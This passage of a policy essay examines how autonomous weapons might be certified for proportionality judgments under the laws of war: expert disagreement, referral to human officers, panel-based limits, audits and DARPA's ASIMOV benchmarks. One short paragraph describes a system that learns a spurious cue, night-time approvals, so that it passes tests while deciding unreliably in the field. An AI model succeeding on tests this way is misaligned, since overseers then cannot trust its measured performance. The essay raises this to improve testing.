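Disagreement among experts supports the ICRC on one point, because it suggests there is no settled answer for an engineer to copy. But it also weakens the claim that human judgment is especially accurate, since officers who differ by a factor of six or seven cannot all be close to a single correct limit, if there is one. Responsibility is a better argument for human judgment, because a commander can explain why she accepted eight deaths, change her mind when questioned, and face punishment. That argument would be stronger if courts and armies held commanders responsible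 more often.

### The reply that humans do no better

Supporters of autonomous weapons can object that critics demand more of machines than of officers. Armies do not require a colonel to agree with other colonels about proportionality before giving him a command. Supporters can argue that a system should likewise not fail certification if its decisions are within the range that reasonable commanders make.

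Certification cannot reasonably require a perfect score on proportionality and distinction judgments, because officers disagree with each other and so none of them could achieve one. But this disagreement does not show that any particular system has reached the human standard. Testing that would first require a study of how serving military lawyers judge realistic cases, which no one has yet done.

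Copying one commander's judgment into many weapons also risks repeating the same mistake in all of them. Suppose 10 out of 100 commanders would accept far too much civilian harm. If each commands one operation, about 10 operations will be too permissive. If a developer instead copies one randomly chosen commander's judgment into 100 weapons, there is a 90% chance that none will be too permissive and a 10% chance that all of them will. The expected number is 10 in both cases. If someone noticed the copied mistake, a single update could correct it in every weapon.

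Commanders also have to justify their reasoning. A system might approve the same strikes as a careful officer because it has learned that such officers usually approve strikes at night. It would score well if tested at night, but its decisions would be unreliable by day.

### Designs for a certificate

The most modest design scores a system only on cases where experts agree. For example, a weapon that would bomb a marked hospital with no fighters near it should fail, and no school of lawyers would dispute that. The *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, catalogues realistic settings in which armed forces might use autonomous weapons for targeting, and could supply some of the cases. A panel would still have to write and compare the answers.

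Testing a system on cases where experts largely agree works as a minimum requirement, but it leaves out the cases they dispute. Suppose experts largely agree on 700 of 1,000 cases and a system gets 693 of those right. It scores 99%, but the test provides no evidence about the other 300. If the army then uses the weapon in a city, most of the decisions may resemble those 300.

An army could fill that gap by requiring the system to refer every other case to a person. Testers would then have to measure how often the system recognises a contested case, because it won't refer one that it mistakes for a clear case. Referral also takes staff time. If a group of weapons finds 200 possible targets a day and refers 60, an officer who spends five minutes on each will need five hours. People reviewing long queues may start to approve whatever the machine suggests. An enemy can also jam the radio link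 that referrals depend on. Referral makes an officer responsible for the decision, but it doesn't remove the disagreement, because the officer will give one of the several answers that experts give.

Testers could also accept any answer within the range of experts' answers. If they used the middle half of the officers' answers for the headquarters, a system could pass with a limit anywhere from 30 to 200 civilian deaths. A developer whose customer wanted the system to refuse fewer strikes would have a reason to choose 200. With that limit, the system could approve an attack expected to kill 150 civilians, which at least half of those officers would refuse.

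A stricter version would allow a strike only if at least three-quarters of the panel would order it. With the same officers, the limit would be about 30 expected civilian deaths. The military would lose some strikes that at least half of the officers would order, such as one expected to kill 40 civilians. The limit would still depend on who sat on the panel, and an army would need its own measurements before it used either version.

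Each state could use its own military lawyers to write the answers. This fits the present law best, because each state conducts its own weapons reviews and can choose a lawful reading where the law is disputed. It would also settle practical questions, such as whether an armed group's cook counts as a civilian. But certificates from two countries could mean different things. If an ally bought the weapon, the ally's lawyers would have to check every answer that depended on the seller's reading. Austria warned at the September meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law, according to the United Nations transcript.

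A ministry can also bias the result by choosing which lawyers it asks. The risk is greater if the lawyers work for the people who want the weapon, or fear for their careers. The ministry could reduce it by having a dozen lawyers from different commands answer separately, and by keeping the dissenting answers in the file that goes to the approving official. This would take some weeks of work and produce a document that the ministry's critics would want to see.

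Finally, an inspector can audit the process instead of the answers. Cohen's proposal to judge commanders by the care they take would also apply to developers. An inspector could check who set the weapon's limits, whether the test conditions resembled the planned use, whether anyone retested the weapon after an update, and how old its target data was. The last check might have caught the database entry that still listed the school in Minab as part of a naval base. Inspectors can agree on most of these points even if they disagree about how much civilian harm is excessive.

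An audit needs records that investigators can follow from an attack back to the data and people behind it. The UN experts removed traceability from their final text, so a state could endorse it without keeping such records. Many of these records would also be secret. A developer could also document every step carefully and still build a weapon that allows too many deaths.

A certificate that combines factual tests, strict operating limits and an audit depends less on experts agreeing than the other designs do. Certifiers could truthfully state that a weapon recognises certain vehicles at a certain error rate, stays within a certain area and stops when it loses contact. Testing it on cases where experts agree could then expose gross failures. Certifiers could not state that the weapon judges proportionality correctly, so a person would have to make that judgment for each operation. The army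 would lose some of the speed and independence that made autonomous weapons attractive.

### ASIMOV

In 2024 DARPA, the agency behind In the Moment, launched a separate programme to measure whether autonomous weapons are ready for ethically difficult situations. It is called ASIMOV, short for Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values. That December, DARPA named seven contractors, including Lockheed Martin, Kitware and the University of New South Wales. Their task is to develop benchmarks, not weapons. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military situation is and how well an autonomous system can handle a situation of that difficulty.

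The contractors planned to use software to generate many variations of a scenario. They might start with a tank in an empty desert, then add a farmhouse, a family and an unreliable radio link, and record where a system starts to fail. One contractor, CoVar, proposed to represent each scenario and the commander's intentions as a network of linked facts that both people and machines can read. A separate group advises the programme on ethical, legal and social questions.

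DARPA's 2024 announcements describe plans and contractors but contain no test results, so they provide no evidence that different teams would rate the same scenario as equally difficult, or that a high score predicts lawful behaviour in the field.

Disagreement might be more useful for certification than elsewhere. A case is probably easy if 95 of 100 officers give the same answer, and probably hard if they split 50–50. A benchmark could use that split to rate difficulty without treating either answer as correct, and an army could then certify a weapon only for easy cases. The rating would fail where experts share a mistake, as they might after watching the same misleading drone video.
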